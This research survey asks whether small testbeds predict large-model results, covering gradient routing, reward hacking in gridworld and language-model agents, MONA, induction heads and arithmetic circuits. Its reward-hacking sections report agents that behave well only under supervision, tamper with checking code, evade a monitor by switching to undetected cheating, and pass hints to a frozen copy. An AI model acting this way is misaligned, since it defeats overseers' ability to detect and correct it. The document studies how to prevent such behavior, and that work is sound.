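| | 2024 version | SGTM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mask blocks | Gradients at neuron outputs | Updates to parameters | Updates to parameters |
| Labels apply to | Individual tokens | Whole documents | Batches from one subject |
| What the kept part learns from labeled unwanted text | Little, or the opposite, on chosen tokens | Nothing | Everything in a random share of batches |
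| Largest language model tested | 0.7 billion | 254 million | 5 billion |

The idea that carried over from one version to the next was to limit which parameters learn from unwanted text, let the whole network use those parameters for predictions, and delete them afterwards. Ward and colleagues have since adapted it to reinforcement learning. Each version also moved from stories to more realistic text with few changes beyond its settings. SGTM kept its advantage over filtering, and GRAM again matched filtering when the labels were complete, but the 2024 version lost its advantage on Wikipedia. This is still a reasonable record for small testbeds, because researchers could test both later versions on stories before running tests that needed more compute, and the comparison on TinyStories pointed toward the better design.

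These experiments all measure how well a model predicts the next token, so they do not show that a model has become less useful to someone with bad intentions. A modest rise in loss could mean that the model has lost a crucial step in a procedure or that it has forgotten some terminology. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. No one knows whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure that it ever will.

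## Whether gridworld results carry over to language-model agents

A gridworld agent usually starts from random parameters and has four possible moves, while a language model starts with extensive knowledge and can write almost anything. Some gridworld results still hold for language models. Both learn to exploit flaws in their rewards during reinforcement learning, and two training methods that prevented this in gridworlds also worked on language models. But gridworld tests less reliably showed which parts of a method are necessary and why it works. Most of the language-model tasks were also artificial, so it is unclear how well the methods would work in commercial training.

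### What the first safety gridworlds were for

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests agents for unsafe behavior on boards no larger than 10 by 10 squares. The paper calls these boards "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that fails on something so simple is unlikely to be safe in the real world, where testing is much harder. It also warns that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, so an algorithm that passes may still be unsafe.

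Each board has a reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers wanted. On one board, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. A shortcut crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. The designers want it to take the long way every time, so the hidden score subtracts 30 for the shortcut even when the supervisor is absent. On another board, the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. The designers want it to sail around the track, but it can earn just as many points by going back and forth over one arrow.

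Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for a million moves each. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away and to go back and forth in the boat race. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Leike and colleagues expected it, since neither algorithm can learn about the hidden score. They also noted that an agent has a reason to overcome obstacles that reduce its reward, such as a board that changes after training, but no reason to correct a flawed reward, a difference that matters for more capable agents.

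### Language models on the same boards

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) drew these boards in text characters and had language models choose the moves. Without any training on the boards, all four models in the first test nearly solved the one where the agent must reach a goal without walking into water. But on the absent-supervisor board, they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

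These first results are hard to interpret because the prompts did not explain the task or the rewards, so some of the apparent cheating was probably confusion. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9 without instructions and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. A version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without instructions.

Good scores could also mislead. One board tests whether an agent will go out of its way to disable an off switch. The reasoning model scored well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an item to collect. An agent trained from scratch on the board would have no prior associations with the letters on the squares.

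Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the boards. Before training, the models did equally badly on both scores, and training created the gap between the two scores. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to go back and forth. They earned about 22 points of reward, but their hidden scores ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

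On the supervisor board, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Both gaps are about 15, as we would expect from an agent that always takes the shortcut when it is alone, since the hidden penalty is 30 and the supervisor is absent half the time. But an agent that also took the shortcut under supervision would lose an average of 15 points to the visible penalty, so its reward could not exceed 35. The larger model must therefore usually have taken the safe route when the supervisor was present. It had apparently learned to behave well only under supervision, as the two algorithms did in 2017.

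Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. In their view, a competent model finds a rewarding shortcut so quickly that it never discovers the safe route. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, more detailed credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness, but none of these helped. Better exploration could not be enough on the supervisor board, though, because whenever the agent is alone, the training reward is higher for the shortcut the designers don't want than for the safe route.

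The trained models did well on a board where a lake of lava shifts between training and testing, a test both algorithms had failed in 2017. This fits Leike and colleagues' distinction, since more capable agents coped better with a changed board but still exploited flawed rewards.

All of this work still used small boards, and Çağatan and Zhao leave agents that write code or use tools to future work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) offers one way to compare the two settings, pairing five of the boards with text scenarios that raise the same safety concerns in office and software work, such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance.

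### Diamonds, ghosts and missing labels

Cloud and colleagues used a 5-by-5 gridworld to test whether gradient routing could help when a trainer can rarely check what an agent did. The agent was meant to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost.

At the start of each episode, every square gets a flag with a fixed probability, called the oversight level. If the agent finishes on a flagged square, the trainer finds out whether it reached the diamond or the ghost. Otherwise the trainer knows only that it reached one of them. The agent can see the flags, so it can learn to behave differently when the trainer can't check. About 90% of boards have no flag on either object at an oversight level of 5% (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), and about 98% at a level of 1%.

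The policy network, which has about 273,000 parameters, contains two small networks called experts. A third network, the gate, decides how much each expert contributes to the choice of move. Training works as follows:

1. **If the agent reaches a flagged diamond,** only the diamond expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to rely on that expert. A flagged ghost does the same for the ghost expert.
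2. **If the agent reaches an unflagged object,** the whole network learns in the ordinary way.
3. **After training,** the researchers override the gate so that only the diamond expert chooses the moves.

Cloud and colleagues compared this with two baselines. In naive training, the agent gets −1 for reaching a flagged ghost and +1 for reaching anything else, including an unflagged ghost. In data filtering, it learns only from episodes in which the trainer could see what it reached.

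The naive agent learned to avoid flagged ghosts and to walk into nearby unflagged ones. Hiding the flags would not have helped much at low oversight. At 5% oversight, an agent that couldn't see them would still get an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for reaching a ghost, only slightly less than the 1 it gets for a diamond.

The agent with data filtering never learned the task, however long it trained. Having few episodes doesn't fully explain this, because another version that saw every outcome but discarded just as many episodes eventually learned. One likely problem is that every labeled episode ends on a flagged square, so the filtered agent gets little practice on boards without flags, which make up most of the test.

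Cloud and colleagues measured success by the average discounted return on 512 random boards. With 1% oversight, the diamond expert beat both baselines. With 5%, it performed about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The baselines' improvement at higher levels was partly due to the test boards, more of which then had flags, which made the naive agent behave well.

Cloud and colleagues describe their gridworld setting as simplistic and narrow. They also point out that the method works only if the agent still behaves sensibly after part of it is removed. In the gridworld, reaching a diamond and reaching a ghost are separate goals, so each can have its own expert. But a coding agent probably uses many of the same skills to solve a problem and to cheat on it.

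### Early stopping and a dispute about oversight

Researchers who reran the experiment in 2026 found that adding early stopping, a standard machine-learning technique, to the naive baseline removed most of gradient routing's advantage. The naive agent's true performance rises early in training and then falls as the agent learns to exploit the missing labels. The researchers therefore set aside some labeled episodes for validation, tested the agent on them regularly and kept the version that scored best.

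Over eight runs at 1% oversight, the naive agent with early stopping scored slightly below gradient routing. At other oversight levels, the two were roughly equal. The comparison across levels is approximate because the researchers read Cloud and colleagues' results off a graph. Both methods were also unstable when labels were very scarce.

This undermines the claim that gradient routing was needed to get good behavior from so few labels on this board, but it doesn't affect the finding that routing put the two behaviors in separate experts, which early stopping can't do. An agent trained with early stopping also can't improve beyond its early peak, which was lower than gradient routing's peak.

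Early stopping also depends on validation episodes that resemble those the agent will face in use. This was easy to arrange on the board because flags appeared at random. If real labels were available only for easy tasks, the validation score might be a poor measure of performance on hard ones. And if the agent can see the flags in validation episodes, it could score well on them by behaving well only when it sees a flag. The method would then work only because training stopped before the agent learned to do this.

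The same researchers objected to Cloud and colleagues' description of the experiment as a test of scalable oversight. They use that term for methods that help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a human. On the board, the trainer can easily judge an outcome but sees very few of them. The researchers would call this semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a few reliable labels and many unlabeled episodes.

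The results stand, but this objection limits what they show. Success on the board is some evidence about learning from scarce, correct labels, but very little about learning from labels given by a person the agent has fooled. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the 2016 paper that Cloud and colleagues cite for "scalable oversight" lists semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one approach to it. But Leike and colleagues had left scalable oversight out of their own boards because it was hard to express as a gridworld, and that difficulty remains here because anyone can recognise a ghost on the board.

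### Gradient routing in pretrained language models

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze a pretrained model and add two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to each MLP. One adapter is meant to learn the intended task, and the other is meant to learn to cheat.

A monitor checks each attempt and flags some of the cheating. Training on flagged attempts updates only the cheating adapter, with double the usual gradient because the intended-task adapter gets none. Training on all other attempts updates both adapters. In separate anchor training, the model uses only the intended-task adapter, usually in an environment where it can't cheat. After training, the researchers delete the cheating adapter.

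In the gridworld, labels were missing at random, whereas Ward and colleagues' monitor catches some forms of cheating and always misses others. The monitor's consistent gaps are closer to the problem companies face, because a model can learn what a monitor tends to miss.

One toy task shows how a penalty can teach a model to evade a monitor. The model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?", and a correct answer earns 1 point. A flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of four filler words, but the monitor recognizes only three of them. With a penalty of 10, a correct answer with one recognized filler word earns 1.1 − 10 = −8.9. A correct answer earns 1.1 with the fourth word and 1 with no filler, so training favors the fourth word. Under GRAFT, the monitor doesn't affect the reward, so all four words earn the same bonus and the model has no reason to prefer the one the monitor misses.

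Ward and colleagues tried GRAFT on six such tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, using three runs per method. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the models still cheated at a high rate in ways it couldn't detect. Models trained with GRAFT cheated least overall and still improved on the intended tasks. They also cheated less than models trained with penalties when the monitor randomly missed up to 90% of the detectable cases, though they often did worse on the task itself.

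The result depended on which kinds of cheating the monitor caught. When Ward and colleagues swapped which filler words the monitor could detect in an addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The method works only if what the cheating adapter learns from flagged attempts also applies to unflagged ones. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt and never practiced sorting, so GRAFT had no good behavior to keep.

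### An arithmetic task with 8 billion parameters

The next test used Qwen3-8B, which has about 30,000 times as many parameters as the gridworld policy. In each problem, the model has to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, for example 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It also returns the code that checks its answer, so it can earn full reward by tampering with the problem or the check. The monitor catches only one form of tampering, which it catches every time.

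| Qwen3-8B | Tampering rate | Correct answers when tampering is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60% |
| Reward penalty | about 26% | not stated |
| GRAFT without routing | about 22% | about the same as GRAFT |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 79% |

The GRAFT figures are averages over eight runs, while each baseline had three runs. Ward and colleagues report an improvement in correct answers of about 16 percentage points in one place, but the improvement calculated from the table is 19. Before they deleted the cheating adapter, the GRAFT model tampered on up to 38% of problems. The penalty method scored perfectly on its own monitor because the model had switched from the form of tampering that the monitor detected to another.

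The low tampering rate depended on routing, since the rate was 22% with the same adapters but no routing. GRAFT did not always outperform other methods, as inoculation prompting did equally well when only half of the problems allowed tampering. This technique requests or permits the unwanted behavior in the prompt during training and removes that text afterwards.

The baselines did not include early stopping, which had worked very well in the gridworld. Early stopping would probably be harder to use here, because someone watching only the monitor would see detected tampering disappear and have no signal to stop training as undetected tampering increased.

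Ward and colleagues also tested whether the cheating adapter had learned something broader than one arithmetic task. On programming problems that allowed similar tampering, the model cheated 40% of the time with the adapter and 10% without it, compared with 11.5% before training. But in four of five prompt variants that looked less like the original training, the adapter barely changed the cheating rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter's effect therefore extended beyond the arithmetic task but still depended on the format of the prompt.

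### Imitating coding agents with 32 billion parameters

The largest test used Qwen3-32B and came closest to the work of a real coding agent. The model learned by imitating records of other AI systems working through multi-step software tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and Ward and colleagues labeled a random 20% of those. They then ran the trained model on 99 new tasks with weaknesses in their grading.

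When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did not cheat on any task, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest records. Without routing, the same adapters led to cheating on about 80% of tasks.

Under normal prompts, nearly all the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing was among them, and it solved more tasks correctly than full GRAFT. Full GRAFT's advantage therefore appeared mainly when the prompt asked for cheating, and Ward and colleagues note that ignoring such a request may not always be desirable.

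Each method was trained only once. Zero cases in 99 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, even before allowing for differences between runs. This experiment also used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and its labels were missing at random. So the largest model in which gradient routing has reduced cheating during reinforcement learning has 8 billion parameters, and it answered each problem in a single turn.

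The main gridworld result held up in a much larger model on a different task. Penalizing only the misbehavior that a trainer could see taught the agent to misbehave elsewhere, while routing and deletion avoided this. Ward and colleagues had to redesign much of the method, so the gridworld's success was a reason to try the idea on language models, but not evidence that the original version would work on them.

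### Where the toy tasks and larger models disagreed

Anchor training seemed essential in some of the toy tasks. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six and below that of the untrained model in another. Anchor training made no significant difference in the arithmetic task with Qwen3-8B. The model got 77.8% of answers right without it (three runs) and 79.2% with it (eight runs), with tampering rates of 0.4% and 1.6%, respectively.

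Model size may not be why anchor training mattered more in the toy tasks than for Qwen3-8B. The toy runs lasted 500 to 2,000 training steps, compared with 200 for Qwen3-8B, and Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor training would matter more in longer runs. The anchor tasks also differed. The toy models practiced on the original task with a penalty for flagged cheating, while Qwen3-8B practiced on separate programming problems. A researcher who relied on the toy tasks would have included a step that the larger run could do without. If a suitable environment is available, the unneeded step adds fairly little to the run, since anchor attempts made up only about 6% of each batch for Qwen3-8B. Leaving out a step that a larger model needs, however, could ruin an expensive run.

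The other disagreement is about why gradient routing works. The method succeeded in both Shilov and colleagues' story models and Ward and colleagues' toy reinforcement-learning tasks. But the reinforcement-learning tasks did not clearly show the gradient pattern that was Shilov and colleagues' most direct evidence for absorption, the proposed mechanism.

Reinforcement learning also allows an explanation of GRAFT's success that can't apply to a model trained on a fixed set of stories. A model that already earns full reward through detected cheating gains little from discovering another way to cheat, so it may rarely cheat in undetected ways. Ward and colleagues think this happened in the arithmetic task. If so, GRAFT succeeded there partly because the cheating adapter kept the model from exploring, and GRAFT might do worse if undetected cheating earned more reward.

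### A shortcut that made an irrelevant vector work

Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties fail, and they don't know how often this happens in practice. Penalties worked well in another environment, described in *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could exploit a loophole in the grading. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat 0.09% of the time. When trained without countermeasures, it discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

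Penalties based on a perfect monitor and on a simple classifier of the model's activations both kept cheating near zero, even though the classifier was right only 80% of the time. But when the experimenters randomly reversed 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts, one of three runs learned to cheat, bringing the average cheating rate to 15%. A monitor's accuracy therefore predicted poorly how well it would work as a penalty, and a single run could easily have been misleading.

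In July 2026, another researcher used this environment to test whether gradient routing could work without labeled attempts. The researcher planned to collect about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions and subtract the model's average internal activity on one set from that on the other. This difference is a steering vector, a direction that should correspond to cheating. Attempts whose internal activity points in this direction would then update only the part of the network to be deleted.

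The original training took about three hours on four high-end graphics cards. It would have taken more than 40 hours on the single card available to the researcher, who therefore used smaller batches and added four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps. The model learned to cheat sooner, which cut the run to five hours.

Gradient routing then seemed to work perfectly. As a check, the researcher repeated the experiment with a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves, and it worked just as well.

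| Vector used for routing | Cheating after deletion |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The shortcut made the problem too easy. The added solutions all involved cheating and came from a different source, while the model had written everything else. Gradient routing could therefore succeed by separating text by its source rather than by whether it involved cheating. Adding the same number of honest solutions from that source would have reduced this confound.

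The researcher next collected honest and cheating solutions that the model had written itself. No steering vector reliably separated them. On a measure where 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.5, and the vampire vector scored 0.37. Using the pairs to set the adapters' starting values worked somewhat better. Deleting one adapter then reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%. But a control with the direction reversed also ended with about 22% cheating, so the vector's contents may explain little of the improvement.

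The model had 4 billion parameters in both the original and the reduced experiment, so a smaller network did not cause the error. The researcher had changed the data to save time, which created a difference between honest and cheating examples that would not exist in ordinary training. A larger model would have had the same problem. Repeated runs would not have exposed it, but testing the irrelevant vector did, with little effort.

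### MONA in a gridworld and two language-model tasks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the same method in a gridworld and on language models, which allows a more direct comparison. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later payoff possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the whole discounted return. MONA keeps only the action's own reward, r₁, and replaces all the later ones with an overseer's approval:

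MONA credit = r₁ + approval

The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gets no extra reward for secretly preparing to cheat later.

In the gridworld, the agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push in two boxes if it blocks the camera. Suppose the honest plan of pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera to push in two takes 30. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and blocking the camera earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

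| | Writing tests, then code | Judging loan applications | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Calculated exactly |
| Steps per episode | 2 | 2 | Many |
| Runs per method | 10 | 5 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary training led to | Tests that were too easy | Decisions based on hidden hints about nationality | A blocked camera |
| MONA led to | Better code on independent tests | Decisions that ignored nationality | One box in the hole |

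In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, and used that difference when making its decision. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely detected this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

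The main result was the same in all three settings. The language-model results are stronger evidence for the method, because the gridworld result follows almost directly from the method's definition. An agent that gets no credit for future rewards has no reason to block the camera, and Farquhar and colleagues calculated its best moves exactly instead of relying on what a network learned. A language model trained this way might still learn to cheat in two steps by accident or because of habits from pretraining.

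Pretraining did affect the model's behavior in the loan task. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hinted at nationality instead of stating it, probably because it already tended not to mention it. The gridworld agent had no such tendency, so the gridworld could not have revealed this effect.

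MONA failed on the loan task when the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The trained model learned to pass hints to the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible rather than on its outcome. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

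Both language-model tasks were artificial. In the coding task, for example, the prompt told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because without that instruction it already coded too well for training to improve it much.

The gridworld was most useful for questions that the language-model tasks could not address. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent planned and how much random error the overseer's approval contained. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly even when it planned only one step ahead. As the approval got worse, it had to plan further ahead to succeed, but if it planned too far, it began to block the camera. Even with very poor approval, the agent did the task properly over an intermediate range of planning lengths. The language-model episodes had only two steps, which left no planning length between MONA and ordinary training, so Farquhar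 and colleagues could not check whether language models have a similar safe range.

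## Whether mechanisms found in small networks recur in large ones

Some mechanisms first found in small networks also appear in large ones, but they often account for less of the large network's behavior or take a different form. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, appear in models of many sizes. They account for almost all in-context learning in the smallest models, but for much less in larger ones when the term is defined as learning a task from examples. Language models with billions of parameters add numbers in a way that resembles a one-layer network's method for a related task, though researchers have confirmed only some of the steps.

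### What counts as the same mechanism

Two separately trained networks have different parameters, so anyone who claims that they share a mechanism has to specify what they share. Sean Trott lists five possibilities in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*:

| Correspondence | What the two networks have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job |
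| Developmental | Parts that appear at about the same point in training |
| Positional | Parts at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | Parts that interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | Similar geometric arrangements of weights or activations |

Only the functional kind is strictly necessary, in Trott's view, but the others make the claim more convincing.

Trott tested when and where a simple component forms in language models. The component is an attention head that attends to the previous token. The test used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, and covered nine versions of each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each version started from different random values.

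At every size, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. Trott also compared how attention to the previous token grew during training and found an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is better evidence than these correlations. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and focused more strongly on the previous token.

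The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the version. Across sizes, they tended only weakly toward the middle layers. A researcher could therefore use the small models to predict roughly when a larger one would develop such a head, but not in which layer.

Trott chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't generalize here are unlikely to generalize to anything more complicated. The models were closely related, and even the largest was small. The test measured only where the attention heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

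### How induction heads work

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3. They found induction heads in the two-layer models.

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the mechanism works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head copies information from each token to the next. The position of "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
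2. In the second layer, the induction head looks back from the second "Mrs" for a position that records "Mrs" as the previous token. It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism takes two layers because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" have no information in common at first. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training, so the model isn't just recalling common phrases.

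### Induction heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. In every model with more than one layer, the heads formed suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

In-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so by the end the models typically gave the correct token about 49% more probability at the later position. The new skill also made some tokens harder to predict, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter* that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

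To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of a token and the one before it. One-layer models, which do not normally form induction heads, then showed the same improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. They did not switch off heads in their largest models, so their evidence there was mostly correlational.

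Later work confirms that the heads are common in small open models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the strongest induction head in each of eight such models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a standard test, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But switching off that head clearly reduced copying in only some of the models, and switching off the MLP in the same layer could do as much damage or more. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism gets more complex in models with MLPs and more layers, but the basic principle stays the same.

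### The dispute over in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. By 2025, several papers had disputed this, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that predictions improve as the text gets longer. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt.

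Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

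Researchers switched off induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 tasks. Some heads do both jobs to some degree, so the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads on when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally for few-shot learning. In models with over 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

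Other experiments still found a large role for induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, blocked only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B. Performance fell about as much as when they removed those heads completely. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than it had with them but stayed above chance.

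These results may not conflict much. A mechanism that looks for repetition is well suited to artificial sequences and pattern matching. Yin and Steinhardt also argue that earlier experiments removed some heads that played both roles. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) independently found such overlap in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where some but not all of the heads that carried task information also behaved like induction heads on random text.

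*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes induction heads that copy individual tokens from those that copy whole words or their meaning. The word-level heads handle tasks such as translating single words. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The mechanism from the two-layer models was therefore still present, alongside a more abstract version.

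### Training a model not to copy

Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculated that models need the simpler mechanism to learn the more complex one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying less. They left a token out of the loss whenever an induction head could have predicted it from earlier text, which removed about 32% of the training signal.

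The model became much worse at copying random sequences and developed fewer and weaker induction heads. When the researchers instead left out the same number of tokens at random, copying was unaffected. They then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, that can't normally be solved by copying.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
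| Prompts with the correct answer removed from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in the examples by chance. In the second row, where that help is removed, the model discouraged from copying did better. Its few-shot ability also appeared at about the same time in training as the ordinary model's, without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had observed.

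This is good evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs a sudden burst of induction heads. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can happen without any induction heads, because some remained. The main comparison used only one run of each kind, though a pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

Researchers therefore found a real and common mechanism by studying small models, and correctly predicted that it would help larger models use repeated text. But the small models were a poor basis for predicting how much of few-shot learning it would explain. To learn that, researchers had to find the mechanism in a large model, remove it, and measure the effect on few-shot learning.

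### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The same calculation works with angles, where 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer had learned a version of this method. The task was to add two numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, the size that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives in its summary of the work. The network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* sets how far around the circle each step goes. It can then combine two numbers with a standard identity:

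cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The main network used five values of *w*. With only one, neighboring answers can look almost as good as the correct one, but using several together makes the correct answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by ablation and by replacing parts of the network with the corresponding formulas. The replacements did not hurt the network's performance and sometimes improved it.

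In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a model can't rely on the circles alone. For example, 27 and 37 are at the same point on the circle of period 10, but at different points on the line.

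To test the helix, GPT-J was given a problem with the wrong first number, and its activations for that number were then replaced with those from the correct problem. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Using only the values predicted by the helix, which needs nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, while a standard method of compressing the activations to nine numbers raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the original helix's success wasn't just due to a flexible formula.

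In GPT-J, attention heads first bring the two helices together at the last token of the problem. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, which is a substantial gap because this step is the core of the method. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities like the one above.

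There are other reasons for caution. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the standard compression beat the helix on three other tasks, including integer division. Under a rival account, language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb stored in individual neurons. A model could use both methods. Even among one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, researchers have found some that use a different algorithm, known as the "Pizza".

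The small network was still useful because it suggested what to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of rotating numbers from it and ran tests that could have proved the idea wrong. They found that the language models use a similar representation, with circles suited to decimal numbers, but it is less certain that the models use the same algorithm.

### Planning in Sokoban and in poetry

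In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent had no built-in planning procedure, but its network could run the same layers several times before each move.

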